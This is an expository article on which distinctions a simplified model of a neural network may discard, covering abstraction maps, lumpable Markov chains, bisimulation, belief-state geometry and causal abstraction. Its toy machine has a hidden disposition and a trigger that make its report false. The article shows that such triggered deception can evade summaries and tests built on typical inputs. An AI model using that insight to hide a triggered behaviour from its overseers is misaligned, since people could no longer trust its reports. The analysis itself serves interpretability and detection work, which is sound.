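# Which distinctions a coarse-grained model of a neural network may discard

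## What it means to summarise a network by merging its internal states

A coarse-grained model of a neural network is a simplified description in which one summary state stands for many different internal states. The temperature of a gas, for example, is a single number that stands for many different arrangements of molecules. Researchers who study the internals of AI systems simplify in much the same way when they describe part of a computation as "detecting a curve" and ignore the thousands of numbers involved. Every such description discards distinctions. Many of them are harmless to lose, but a network can also reach the same output in two ways, one truthful and one not, that people would want to tell apart. Which distinctions a summary may discard depends on its target question, which is whatever the summary is meant to answer or predict (philosophers call this the explanandum).

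### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through many simple steps arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, using values called weights or parameters that are learned in training and then stay the same for every input. It then usually applies a simple non-linear function. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations, and together they form an activation vector. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations for a lay audience as the long lists of numbers between the words going into a language model and the words coming out.

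Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this running vector as the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

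Here $h_\ell$ is the stream at layer $\ell$, over all positions, and $F_\ell$ is the layer's computation. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original token vectors and everything earlier layers have added. Attention layers move information from one token position to another, and the layers between them work on each position separately. A later Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), calls the stream a shared memory. At the first layer, the stream holds little more than the identity of the current token. By the last, a single multiplication by a fixed matrix turns it into a score for every possible next token.

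A full internal state of this kind, such as the exact activation vector at a layer, is a micro-state. Nobody can read many of them. The larger model in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters and 61 layers. Its residual stream is four times as wide as usual, with four vectors of 7,168 numbers at each position. Across its layers, the stream alone holds about 1.75 million numbers for a single token, which would take a person twenty days to read at one number a second without sleeping. The model accepts a million tokens at once. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists a larger model, Kimi-K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters and 93 layers.

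A network's internal state is hard to understand because of its format as well as its size. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour, so a single number in the stream need not correspond to anything. But a more readable format would not remove the need to simplify, as the AI safety researcher Erik Jenner argues in *Research agenda* (2023), a proposal for a general theory of abstractions of computations. One can rewrite a neural network as a decision tree, a format that people find easy to follow, but the tree would still be far too big to understand. Anything that does well on complicated tasks probably has this problem.

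Simplifying also has advantages. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) observes that nobody would analyse machine intelligence atom by atom, no matter how exact the result, and that the right level of detail is not obvious.

### Cells and abstraction maps

Merging micro-states means treating some of them as equivalent. An equivalence relation has to satisfy three conditions: every state is equivalent to itself; if $a$ is equivalent to $b$, then $b$ is equivalent to $a$; and if $a$ is equivalent to $b$ and $b$ to $c$, then $a$ is equivalent to $c$. "Nearly the same activations" fails the third condition, because a chain of tiny steps can lead from any vector to any other. Merging similar states therefore requires drawing a boundary, and some similar states on either side of it will count as different.

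An equivalence relation sorts the micro-states into groups, or cells, with each micro-state in exactly one cell. The full set of cells is a partition. A coarse-graining is a rule that does this sorting and keeps only the cell, and the function that carries it out is the abstraction map, written $\tau$:

$$\tau : H \to Z, \qquad h \sim h' \ \text{ exactly when } \ \tau(h) = \tau(h')$$

$H$ is the set of micro-states and $Z$ the set of summary values. A variable with values in $Z$ is a macro-variable, as temperature is for the gas. Since $h$ determines $\tau(h)$, a summary cannot hold more information than the micro-state, and it usually holds less.

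One can compare partitions by how much they distinguish. Sorting a pack of cards by suit gives four cells and sorting by colour gives two. Any two cards of the same suit also share a colour, so suit is the finer partition and colour the coarser one. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general definition, under which $\tau_1$ is finer than $\tau_2$ if all states that are equivalent under $\tau_1$ are also equivalent under $\tau_2$. Jenner's equivalent definition requires a function $r$ with $\tau_2 = r \circ \tau_1$, so that anyone who has the finer summary can work out the coarser one. Splitting cells to make a partition finer is called refinement. The ordering is only partial, because in many pairs neither partition is finer than the other, as with sorting cards by rank and by suit.

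The summaries at both ends of this ordering are useless. The finest map keeps every micro-state in its own cell. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit counts as an interpretation of itself in this way, "albeit this is not very useful". The coarsest map puts all micro-states into one cell, so it cannot be wrong about anything. Both pass the basic consistency test in Jenner's agenda, which is whether the summary can be stepped forward on its own and still match the network. He therefore also demands that a summary be small and help to predict some particular aspect of the output. He concedes that much of the difficulty now lies in how vague these two demands are. There are many maps in between, since four states already allow 15 partitions and six allow 203.

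### Explaining a part exactly or the whole roughly

An earlier essay by Jenner, *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* (2022), separates two ways of making a network small enough to understand. One can explain part of it in full, which corresponds to taking a subset in mathematics, or describe the whole of it approximately, which corresponds to taking a quotient, the set of cells that an equivalence relation produces. A chapter of a book is a subset of the text, with the exact wording of one part and nothing about the rest, while a summary is a quotient that covers every chapter but loses the exact wording.

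Jenner's example of a subset explanation is the work on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Researchers traced in detail the small group of components that lets the model complete a sentence about Mary and John with the correct name. His example of a quotient explanation is the familiar account of image networks, in which early layers detect simple features such as curves and later layers combine them into more complicated ones. The two approaches tend to support different kinds of prediction. If the network computes $f : X \to Y$, a subset explanation tends to give $f$ accurately on some smaller set of inputs $X' \subset X$. A quotient explanation tends to give a rougher function $q \circ f$ on all of $X$, where $q$ merges outputs, so it predicts some properties of the output but not the exact output. Jenner presents this as an intuition and expects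 exceptions.

A reader who commented on the essay thought the pairing could just as well be reversed, because a small piece of a network is a simple filter that applies to a great many inputs, while a broad high-level model holds only within some domain of validity, which is a subset. The objection has some force, but Jenner's later agenda in effect removes the contrast by treating a subcircuit as one more abstraction, which keeps the values of some nodes and discards the others. Ignoring part of a network therefore merges its states, because two micro-states that agree on the kept nodes fall into the same cell, however much they differ elsewhere.

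Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, do exactly this with the neurons of a hidden layer. They first reduce each activation to its sign, which is already a merging, and then keep only a chosen few neurons. To score a choice they use the mapping entropy,

$$S_{\text{map}} = \sum_{\phi} p(\phi)\,\log\frac{p(\phi)}{\bar p(\phi)}$$

where $p(\phi)$ is how often the pattern of signs $\phi$ occurs in the data. To get $\bar p(\phi)$, one takes the total probability of each cell and spreads it evenly over the patterns inside. The score is low when little of the original statistics is lost in this round trip. On a synthetic task and on a version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, subnetworks chosen for a low score predicted better than random subsets of the same size, most clearly when only a few neurons remained. The score takes no account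 of what the network's output is for, however, and a very small machine is enough to show how much can depend on that.

### A machine with four intermediate states

The machine takes two inputs, each 0 or 1. One is the truth $x$, say whether a door is locked, and the other is a trigger $t$. The machine also has a fixed disposition $g$, again 0 or 1, which does not change from one input to the next, much as the weights of a trained network do not. It works in two steps:

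$$m = g \ \text{AND}\ t, \qquad y = x \ \text{XOR}\ m$$

$m$ is 1 only if the disposition and the trigger are both 1, and XOR flips the report $y$ whenever $m$ is 1. After the first step, the machine is in one of four intermediate states $(x, m)$.

| State $(x, m)$ | How the machine gets there | Output $y$ | Does $y$ match $x$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | $x = 0$, and $g$ or $t$ is 0 | 0 | yes |
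| (1, 0) | $x = 1$, and $g$ or $t$ is 0 | 1 | yes |
| (0, 1) | $x = 0$, and $g$ and $t$ are both 1 | 1 | no |
| (1, 1) | $x = 1$, and $g$ and $t$ are both 1 | 0 | no |

States (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lead to the output 1. The report is true in (1, 0), where the door is locked, and false in (0, 1), where the door is open. We call states with $m = 0$ "honest" and those with $m = 1$ "deceptive", but only as labels, since a device with a few bits has no beliefs and no intention to mislead. Whether these words apply to anything in a real network is an empirical question.

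The table already merges the eight combinations of $x$, $t$ and $g$ into four states, because three of the four combinations of $g$ and $t$ give $m = 0$. This loses no information needed to predict $y$, since $g$ and $t$ affect the output only through $m$.

### What permission to merge depends on

Two cells are enough to predict the machine's output without error: {(0, 0), (1, 1)} for output 0 and {(1, 0), (0, 1)} for output 1. These cells don't determine whether the report is true, because each contains one state with a true report and one with a false report. Partitioning the states by $m$ does determine whether the report is true, but not what the output is. Neither partition is finer than the other, and answering both questions requires keeping all four states separate.

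The mapping entropy of Mele and colleagues does not detect this failure. Let $g = 1$, and let $x$ and $t$ be independent fair coin tosses, so that each of the four states has probability one quarter. Suppose we keep $x$ and drop $m$. Each cell then has probability one half, and spreading that evenly over its two states restores the original probabilities, so the mapping entropy is zero. Yet $x$ alone predicts $y$ no better than chance. Mapping entropy measures how well the frequencies of the states can be recovered from the summary, so it can be zero even when the summary discards the bit needed to predict $y$.

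The range of inputs matters as much as the question. Take a summary that drops $g$ and predicts $y = x$, which is what an observer would naturally write down after seeing the machine run without the trigger. On all inputs with $t = 0$ it is exact, whatever $g$ is. If $g = 1$, it is wrong on every input with $t = 1$. Nothing about the machine has changed between the two cases, only the set of inputs under consideration. Jenner makes a similar point about a network with a group of neurons that detects trees: if the inputs are white noise, it is much less clear that "tree detector" is still a good description of that group. (He adds that finding one would still be a strong hint that the training data contained trees.)

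An observer who has seen the $g = 1$ machine on all four inputs can do better and write $y = x \ \text{XOR}\ t$. This rule also drops $g$, and it is always right as long as nobody intervenes on the machine. An intervention sets an internal state to a chosen value and lets the computation continue from there. If someone sets $g$ to 0 and presents the trigger, the machine outputs $x$, but the rule predicts the opposite. The rule also fails if they set $m$ to 1 with $g$ unchanged and no trigger present. A summary can therefore discard $g$ if it is only used to forecast the unmodified machine, but not if it is used to predict what would happen if the disposition were removed.

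The remaining choice is how much error to accept, which in practice is rarely zero. Jenner expects nearly every abstraction people use on neural networks to be "leaky", meaning that it matches the network only approximately, and a commenter on his agenda argued that the leaks should be the central subject of any such theory. In the toy machine with $g = 1$, suppose that the trigger appears in one input out of 10,000. The summary $y = x$ is then right 99.99 per cent of the time, so it would satisfy almost any tolerance stated as an average, but it fails a tolerance that has to hold for each input separately. The average also doesn't show that the errors all fall on the triggered inputs, where the summary is always wrong. Testing on typical inputs would probably not reveal this either, since a random sample of a thousand contains no trigger about nine times in ten.

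## Merging states that behave alike from then on

A summary can give the right answer now without containing enough information to predict the answer one step later. If a counter goes up by 7 at every tick, someone who knows only its last digit can predict every later last digit, since 2 always becomes 9 and 9 always becomes 6. Knowing only the first digit isn't enough to predict the next first digit, since 12 becomes 19 but 14 becomes 21.

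### The commuting condition

Write $f$ for one step of the computation. A summary can run on its own if there is a function $F$, the summary's own step, such that

$$\tau(f(h)) = F(\tau(h)) \quad \text{for every micro-state } h$$

Running one step and then summarising must give the same result as summarising and then running the summary's own step, $F$ (the two routes must commute). Equivalently, if two states share a cell, their successors must share a cell too, because otherwise $F$ would need two different values for the same input. Each layer of a neural network computes its own function, so the condition becomes $\tau_{\ell+1}(f_\ell(h)) = F_\ell(\tau_\ell(h))$, with a separate abstraction map for every layer.

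This is the consistency test that Jenner proposed in *Research agenda*. He points out that its treatment of time is rigid, because it pairs every step of the computation with exactly one step of the summary. A computer that simulates another may need many steps for each step of the simulated one, and the natural summary would skip the steps in between. Treating a block of transformer layers as a single step can partly avoid this problem.

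### Lumping a Markov chain

The condition has a version for Markov chains, which are random processes that move between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. In *Finite Markov Chains*, Kemeny and Snell (1976) call a chain lumpable with respect to a partition of its states if merging the states in each cell gives a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities for every starting distribution. A chain is lumpable exactly when, for any two cells $A$ and $B$, all states in $A$ have the same total probability of moving into $B$.

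| From | to a | to b | to c | to a or b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

In this chain, a and b may merge. Their transition probabilities within the pair differ a good deal, but from either state the chain stays in the pair with probability 0.8 and moves to c with probability 0.2. The lumped chain's transition matrix has the rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4).

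If row b is changed to (0.1, 0.4, 0.5), the chance of moving to c is 0.5 from b but still 0.2 from a, so a and b fail the test for merging. If they are merged anyway, the resulting process has memory. Just after the chain leaves c, it is in a with probability two thirds and in b with probability one third, which gives a 30 per cent chance of returning to c at the next step. If it doesn't return, the chance rises to about 34 per cent, then 36, and so on towards 37. An observer who sees only "c" or "not c" therefore has to count the steps since the last c to predict as well as possible, and this requires infinitely many states, although the full chain has only three.

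Kemeny and Snell's example is the weather in the Land of Oz, where each day is nice, rainy or snowy. Rain and snow may be merged into "bad weather" because a nice day follows either of them with probability 1/4. Merging nice days with snow is not allowed, since rain follows a nice day with probability 1/2 but a snowy day with probability 1/4. An allowed merge also preserves some other quantities exactly. For example, the average wait for a nice day is four days, whether starting from rain, snow or the merged "bad weather" state.

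They also study a weaker property, which requires the merged process to be a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution but not necessarily for all. In one example the merged cell contains two states, $s_2$ and $s_3$. If $s_3$ starts out exactly twice as likely as $s_2$, this ratio persists and the merging is exact. If the chain starts in $s_3$ for certain, the merging is badly wrong, because the chance of leaving the merged cell is 0 at one step and 35/48 at the next.

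Small violations can also add up. Suppose that, whatever state the process is in, the summary's forecast of the next cell is off by at most one percentage point for any event. After 61 steps, the number of layers in DeepSeek-V4, the forecast can be off by as much as 46 points. This is the worst case, and errors often cancel or fade, but a small error at each step does not guarantee a small error over the whole run. Jenner thought this accumulation might be the main difficulty with approximate abstractions.

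### Splitting cells until the condition holds

One can find a summary that meets the condition by starting from the distinctions that must be kept and adding only those that prediction requires. This procedure is partition refinement:

1. Put two states in the same cell if they agree on everything that must be kept.
2. Look for a cell containing two states whose successors lie in different cells. For a random process, look for two states with different probabilities of moving into some cell.
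3. Split that cell so that such states are apart.
4. Repeat until no cell needs splitting.

A kitchen timer has 0, 1, 2 or 3 seconds left and a display that is either red or blue, which makes eight states. At 0 it rings and stays there. The model only has to keep whether the timer is ringing, so the procedure starts with two cells, {0} and {1, 2, 3}, each containing both colours. The timer moves to 0 from 1 but not from 2 or 3, so 1 splits off. Then 2 and 3 split, because 2 moves into the new cell {1} while 3 moves to 2. No more splits follow, which leaves four cells, one for each number of seconds. The colour is dropped because it never affects when the timer rings.

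Every split is necessary, because if the summary has to separate the successors of two states, it has to separate the states too. The final partition is therefore the coarsest one that keeps the required distinctions and commutes. The procedure always ends on a finite set of states, but the set can be far too large to enumerate. A layer of 100 neurons has about $10^{30}$ sign patterns, even if one ignores the size of each activation.

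### Bisimulation and what a logic can express

Computer scientists arrived at the same idea by asking when two programs or machines are equivalent. They allow several actions from a state, and the same action may lead to several states. Two states $s$ and $t$ are bisimilar if every move from one can be matched by a move from the other, forever. Whenever an action can lead from $s$ to $s'$, the same action must be able to lead from $t$ to some $t'$ that is bisimilar to $s'$, and vice versa. For random processes, bisimilar states must have equal probabilities of moving into each cell under each action, which is Kemeny and Snell's test applied to each action separately.

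Bisimilarity is stricter than allowing the same sequences of actions. For example, one vending machine takes a coin and then lets the customer choose between tea and coffee. A second machine selects either tea or coffee when it takes the coin, and then offers only that drink. Both machines allow exactly two sequences, coin then tea and coin then coffee, but they are not bisimilar, because the second machine has no state after the coin that offers both drinks.

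A theorem by Matthew Hennessy and Robin Milner connects this with logic. Their language contains "true", "not", "and", and formulas of the form $\langle a \rangle \varphi$, which means that one can perform action $a$ and reach a state where $\varphi$ holds. If every action leads to only finitely many states, then two states are bisimilar exactly when they satisfy the same formulas. The distinctions that may go are therefore those that no formula of the language can express. The vending machines differ on the formula

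$$\langle \text{coin} \rangle \big( \langle \text{tea} \rangle\, \text{true} \ \text{and} \ \langle \text{coffee} \rangle\, \text{true} \big)$$

which is true of the machine that leaves the choice open and false of the other.

The choice of logical language determines which states count as equivalent. Without "not" and "and", formulas can only describe which sequences of actions are possible, and the two vending machines are then equivalent. States that are still together after $k$ rounds of refinement agree on every formula with at most $k$ nested actions, meaning every formula that looks at most $k$ steps ahead. Jenner suspects that the one-sided relation, where one system can match every move of another but not necessarily the reverse, is more relevant for summarising neural networks, since a summary is meant to be simpler than the network.

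### Why the smallest summary may explain nothing

*Research agenda* left open whether there is always a single smallest abstraction that meets the commuting condition and contains some required information. Jenner soon showed that there is. For a deterministic computation one can even write it down. Let $h \sim_0 h'$ mean that two states agree on everything that must be kept. The coarsest commuting partition then merges $h$ and $h'$ exactly when

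$$f^n(h) \sim_0 f^n(h') \quad \text{for every } n \ge 0$$

where $f^n$ means $n$ steps of the computation. States that agree at every later time still agree at every later time after one more step, so this partition commutes. Any other commuting partition that keeps the required distinctions must be at least as fine, since it can merge only states that stay together from then on. Jenner's own proof is more abstract. He considers the operation that adds to a partition whatever is needed to predict its next cell, and uses a general theorem (by Knaster and Tarski) to show that this operation has a smallest fixed point.

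He then noticed that the result is trivial in the case people usually care about, where the required information concerns only the final output. A map that takes any intermediate state, runs the rest of the computation and records the answer is a valid abstraction map. The summary already contains the answer, so its own step does nothing and the condition holds exactly. This is also the smallest possible map, since any other map that determines the answer must also determine this map's value. It puts all internal states that lead to the same output into one cell. But the summary doesn't describe how the network computes, because the abstraction map has done the whole computation itself.

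Jenner proposes requiring the abstraction map to be simple, so that the rest of the network cannot be hidden inside it. He also became less convinced that minimal abstractions are useful. Exact commutation requires keeping every distinction that affects the future, however small the effect, and for a real network this may often mean keeping nearly the full computation.

In the machine with the four states $(x, m)$, refinement that starts from the output alone stops at the two output cells, each of which merges an honest state with a deceptive one. The procedure is working correctly, since it adds exactly the distinctions that the starting partition requires. Anyone who cares about honesty therefore has to separate honest states from deceptive ones in the starting partition.

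The distinction between states (1, 0) and (0, 1) can matter again over a longer run. Suppose the machine keeps $m$ fixed and then reports on a second door, with truth $x_2$ and report $y_2 = x_2 \ \text{XOR}\ m$. The two states still give the same first report, but for any given $x_2$ they give opposite second reports, so refinement separates them even if it starts from the reports alone. This only works if the person predicting knows $x_2$. Suppose instead that each door is locked with probability one half, independently of the others, and an observer records only the reports. The honest and the deceptive machine then both produce a series of fair coin flips, so the observer cannot tell them apart from any number of reports.

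### Histories that predict the same future

Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of work on chaotic systems, applies the same kind of merging to an observer's past. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that can follow:

$$\Pr(\text{future} \mid \text{history}) = \Pr(\text{future} \mid \text{history}')$$

Causal states meet the commuting condition if the update also takes the new observation as input. If two histories predict the same future and the same token follows both, the longer histories also predict the same future.

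For a source with hidden states, an observer can track the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. These probabilities form the belief state $\eta$. When token $x$ arrives, one updates it by

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where entry $(i, j)$ of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the source emits $x$ and moves from hidden state $i$ to $j$, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Histories with the same belief state always share a causal state. The reverse can fail if the description of the source contains redundant hidden states.

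*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a source that repeatedly emits 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees 0 followed by 1 knows that the random bit comes next. After 1 followed by 0, two positions in the cycle are equally likely. In both cases the next token is 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the token after it is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a one-in-four chance of being 0 in the second. A summary built to predict only the next token could merge these histories, but it would then lose the information needed to predict the token after that.

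Language models train mainly on next-token prediction, so it was unclear whether they would keep such distinctions. In 2024 the team trained small transformers on artificial sources and used linear regression to look for belief states in the residual stream. The most telling source emits two random bits and then their XOR. It has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction. Distances between the transformer's representations of these states closely matched distances between the true belief states, with an $R^2$ of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well, with an $R^2$ of 0.31.

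However, the representation appeared only when the team combined the activations of all layers, not in the final layer alone. The commuting condition helps explain why. Later token positions can use information from the earlier layers through attention, so a distinction there can still affect future predictions. Only the fixed matrix that produces the next-token scores uses the last layer's output, so the network can merge states with the same scores there without changing any prediction. Whether states may be merged therefore depends on the layer as well as on the question.

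### What later experiments added

*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) later reported that the belief-state pattern appears gradually as a network learns to predict. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) described how attention modifies the ideal updates.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) made the main extension to ordinary language models in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They prompted six open models with 20,000-token sequences from 40 artificial sources, 30 of them newly designed. Without training the models further, they could decode belief states from the activations, with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the source and the model. For two of the four families of sources, the activations contained clearly more information about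 the belief state than next-token probabilities could explain. Results were mixed for the third family. For the fourth, the belief state and the next-token probabilities are equivalent, so no linear test could separate them. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the extra information affects predictions beyond the next token.

There is also evidence that transformers merge too much. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave every true state of a small world a random label, fine-tuned a trained network on a few labelled examples, and looked at how it labelled the rest. A network that organises its inputs by true state should give the same label to inputs in the same state and often different labels to inputs in different states. On Othello and lattice problems, the networks tended instead to group states with the same legal next moves. Two Othello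 boards can have the same legal moves now but different ones after the same move is played on both, so this grouping violates the commuting condition.

These results can both be true, because a network can hold information without using it. Regression finds what one can decode from the activations, whereas Vafa and colleagues measured which distinctions a network relies on when it learns something new. There is strong evidence, at least for artificial sources, that transformers often retain distinctions beyond those needed to predict the next token, but weaker evidence that they later use them.

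Next-token training doesn't guarantee that a single hidden state will contain everything relevant, since attention can always look up earlier tokens again. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) add a second training goal, which requires a small extra network to predict the transformer's next hidden state from its current hidden state and the next token. In effect, this makes the commuting condition a training objective. They prove that if a transformer meets both goals perfectly, its hidden state is a belief state, meaning that it contains all the information in the history that bears on the future.

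Networks can also discard distinctions because a more compact format is available. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five independent processes whose outputs were combined into single tokens. Tracking all joint possibilities takes 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes 10 and loses no information. The networks settled at about 11. The team then replaced some tokens with random ones, which creates correlations between the processes that separate tracking cannot represent. The networks still went to roughly 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, even though this limited their accuracy, and with enough noise they later used more dimensions again. A summary of a half-trained network could therefore be faithful to it and still lack distinctions that the finished network has.

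Merging what a network observes can even make its task harder. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studies sequences produced by agents that react to each other. For two agents with three hidden states each, one of which has three possible actions, the paper's formulas give 26 dimensions for joint beliefs and 10 for separate ones. Coarse-graining the agents' behaviour can remove this saving, so the best predictor of the simplified sequence needs more dimensions than the best predictor of the original. The Markov chain with the changed row b shows the same effect on a small scale, because hiding the difference between a and b turned three predictive states into infinitely many.

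### Merging states when there is something to gain

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, and the states to merge are usually those of its environment. Under the strict rule, two states may merge only if every action has the same expected reward in both and the same probability of leading to each cell. An agent that sees only the cells can still find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) as good as any other. Because this rule often permits little merging, people also use looser ones, such as merging states that share a best action.

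Merging two states can preserve the best policy for one reward and lose it for another, even if nothing else changes. Suppose a robot is holding a parcel, red or blue with equal probability, and must take it through the left or the right door. If any parcel taken through the left door gives the maximum reward of 1, a robot that cannot distinguish the colours can get the maximum by always going left. Now suppose the reward is 1 for taking a red parcel left or a blue parcel right, and 0 otherwise. A robot that sees the colour can still get 1 every time, but with the colours merged, every policy averages one half.

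Even with a single reward function, merging states that share a best action can discard information needed to find the best policy. Suppose the robot chooses which parcel to pick up, and earns a reward of 10 for delivering a red parcel or 1 for a blue one, both at the left door. Going left is best whichever parcel it holds, so the looser rule merges "holding red" with "holding blue". Both choices at the start then appear to lead to the same place, and a robot that plans with the merged states has no reason to prefer the red parcel. It can still follow the best policy, but it can't work out which policy that is from the merged description.

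If nobody knows which reward will apply, the starting partition has to contain every distinction that any possible reward depends on. If any reward is possible, no two states can be merged.

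## Merging states that respond alike to interventions

When $g = 1$ and nobody intervenes, the rule $y = x \ \text{XOR}\ t$ predicts the four-state machine perfectly, but it can fail if someone sets $g$ to 0. A summary meant to predict the effects of such interventions must commute with them as well as with time.

The commuting condition already covers some interventions. If it holds for every micro-state, including those that no input produces, the summary will still predict what follows after an intervention replaces a layer's whole state with any other. But people usually check the condition only on states that real inputs produce. Many interventions also set only part of a state, such as one neuron, and it may be unclear which change in the summary corresponds to that.

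### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations for how they depend on each other. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, and every other variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes. The intervention $\text{do}(X = x)$ replaces the equation for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves all other equations unchanged. If the exogenous variables are random, the model gives one probability distribution for the undisturbed system and one for each intervention.

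A neural network fits this format because its input is exogenous and its architecture and weights determine the equation for each activation. It is an unusually convenient case because all the equations are known and an experimenter can set any activation to any value.

A modeler must also choose which interventions to treat as possible or of interest. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) therefore includes a list of allowed interventions in the model itself. In one of its examples, a room has two light bulbs and a window without curtains, and nobody can reach the switch. The only allowed interventions are removing either bulb or both.

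### Exact transformations

Rubenstein and colleagues asked when two causal models can both describe the same system at different levels of detail. Let $\tau$ map the states of the low-level model to those of the high-level model, and let $\omega$ map each allowed low-level intervention to a high-level one. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model if

$$\tau\big(P_L^{\text{do}(i)}\big) = P_H^{\text{do}(\omega(i))} \quad \text{for every allowed intervention } i$$

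The left side is the distribution of summary values after intervention $i$ on the detailed system. The right side is the summary's prediction for the corresponding intervention. Intervening and then summarising must give the same result as summarising and then intervening.

There are two conditions on $\omega$. First, every high-level intervention must correspond to at least one low-level intervention, so that it can actually be carried out. Second, $\omega$ must preserve order. If intervention $j$ does everything that $i$ does and possibly more, then $\omega(j)$ must do everything that $\omega(i)$ does. For example, suppose that $X_1$ is random, $X_2$ always equals $-X_1$, and the summary keeps only their sum. In the undisturbed system the sum is always 0, while setting $X_2$ to 0 lets the sum vary. Without the order condition, $\omega$ could map "do nothing" in the detailed model to "set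 the sum to 0" in the summary, and "set $X_2$ to 0" to "do nothing". All the probabilities would agree, but the summary would describe an undisturbed system as a manipulated one.

Several familiar simplifications pass the test. One may drop variables that affect nothing else. In a model without causal loops, one may also drop variables that nobody intervenes on, such as $g$ in the untouched four-state machine. Averaging can be exact too. Suppose $n$ variables $W_j$ affect $m$ variables $Z_i$ linearly, and each $W_j$ has the same total effect $a$ on all the $Z_i$ together. The averages then obey

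$$\bar Z = \frac{an}{m}\,\bar W + \text{noise}$$

however the individual $W_j$ produce a given average. This result assumes that interventions set all the $W_j$ together, all the $Z_i$ together, or both. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that none of their examples would remain exact with a larger set of interventions.

### Total cholesterol

Rubenstein and colleagues motivate their definition with the standard example of a failed merging, which comes from the philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines. Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as an important cause of heart disease. To test this, they assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered it. Some experiments found that higher total cholesterol led to more heart disease, and others found less.

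Total cholesterol is the sum of low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL). According to the consensus the paper cites, LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it. Two diets can therefore raise total cholesterol by the same amount but have opposite effects on heart disease, if one raises LDL and the other raises HDL. This means the effect of "raising total cholesterol" is undefined until someone specifies how to raise it. The experiments could contradict each other without any measurement error, because researchers had performed different interventions and described them in the same way. Larger trials would not have resolved the contradiction, because each would only have measured the effect of its own diet more precisely.

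The argument requires only that LDL and HDL have different effects, not that HDL is protective. If risk rises by $b_1$ per unit of LDL and by $b_2$ per unit of HDL, risk depends on the sum alone only when $b_1 = b_2$, which is the averaging result again. Total cholesterol would be a good variable for an outcome that depended only on the sum.

The four-state machine has the same ambiguity once something else reads its intermediate state. Suppose a lamp reads $x$ from that state and lights up when $x = 1$. Putting the machine into the output cell "says 1" fixes the report but not whether the lamp is lit, since the lamp is on in (1, 0) and off in (0, 1).

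### Why exact transformations allow too much

A good summary should ignore only inessential differences. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) showed that exact transformations can also ignore essential differences, and proposed a series of stricter definitions of abstraction.

A particular probability distribution can hide a causal difference. Let $y = x \ \text{XOR}\ u$, where $u$ is a fair coin toss. Whether someone sets $x$ to 0 or to 1, $y$ is 1 with probability one half, so an exact transformation may merge the two values of $x$. Yet for any given toss, changing $x$ changes $y$, and the merging would fail if the coin were slightly biased. Beckers and Halpern give a more extreme example, in which two unrelated models are exact transformations of each other because each has only one possible setting of its exogenous variables and allows no intervention except doing nothing.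 They therefore define a uniform transformation, which requires a match for every distribution over the exogenous variables. This amounts to a match for each individual setting of those variables.

The free choice of $\omega$ causes another problem. In one model, $X_1$ determines $X_2$. In a second model, the two variables have separate outside causes and do not affect each other. Suppose the only allowed interventions are setting $X_1$ in the first model and setting both variables to the same value in the second. After any of these interventions, both variables have the chosen value, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other, although they disagree about whether $X_1$ affects $X_2$. Similarly, an experimenter who only changes two features of a network together cannot tell from those interventions whether one affects the other.

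Finally, the "summary" can be more detailed than the original. If we add a switch to a model, keep it always on, and let the enlarged model behave arbitrarily when the switch is off, the enlarged model still counts as a summary, because no state of the original corresponds to the switch being off. We can rule this out by requiring $\tau$ to be surjective, so that every high-level state summarises at least one low-level state.

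### Deriving the interventions from the summary

The resulting definition is $\tau$-abstraction. It requires a surjective $\tau$, a surjective map $\tau_U$ between outside conditions, and

$$\tau\big(M_L(u, i)\big) = M_H\big(\tau_U(u),\, \omega_\tau(i)\big)$$

for every outside condition $u$ and allowed intervention $i$. Here $M_L(u, i)$ is the state that the detailed model ends up in, and $M_H$ works the same way for the summary. The high-level interventions are exactly those that correspond to an allowed low-level one.

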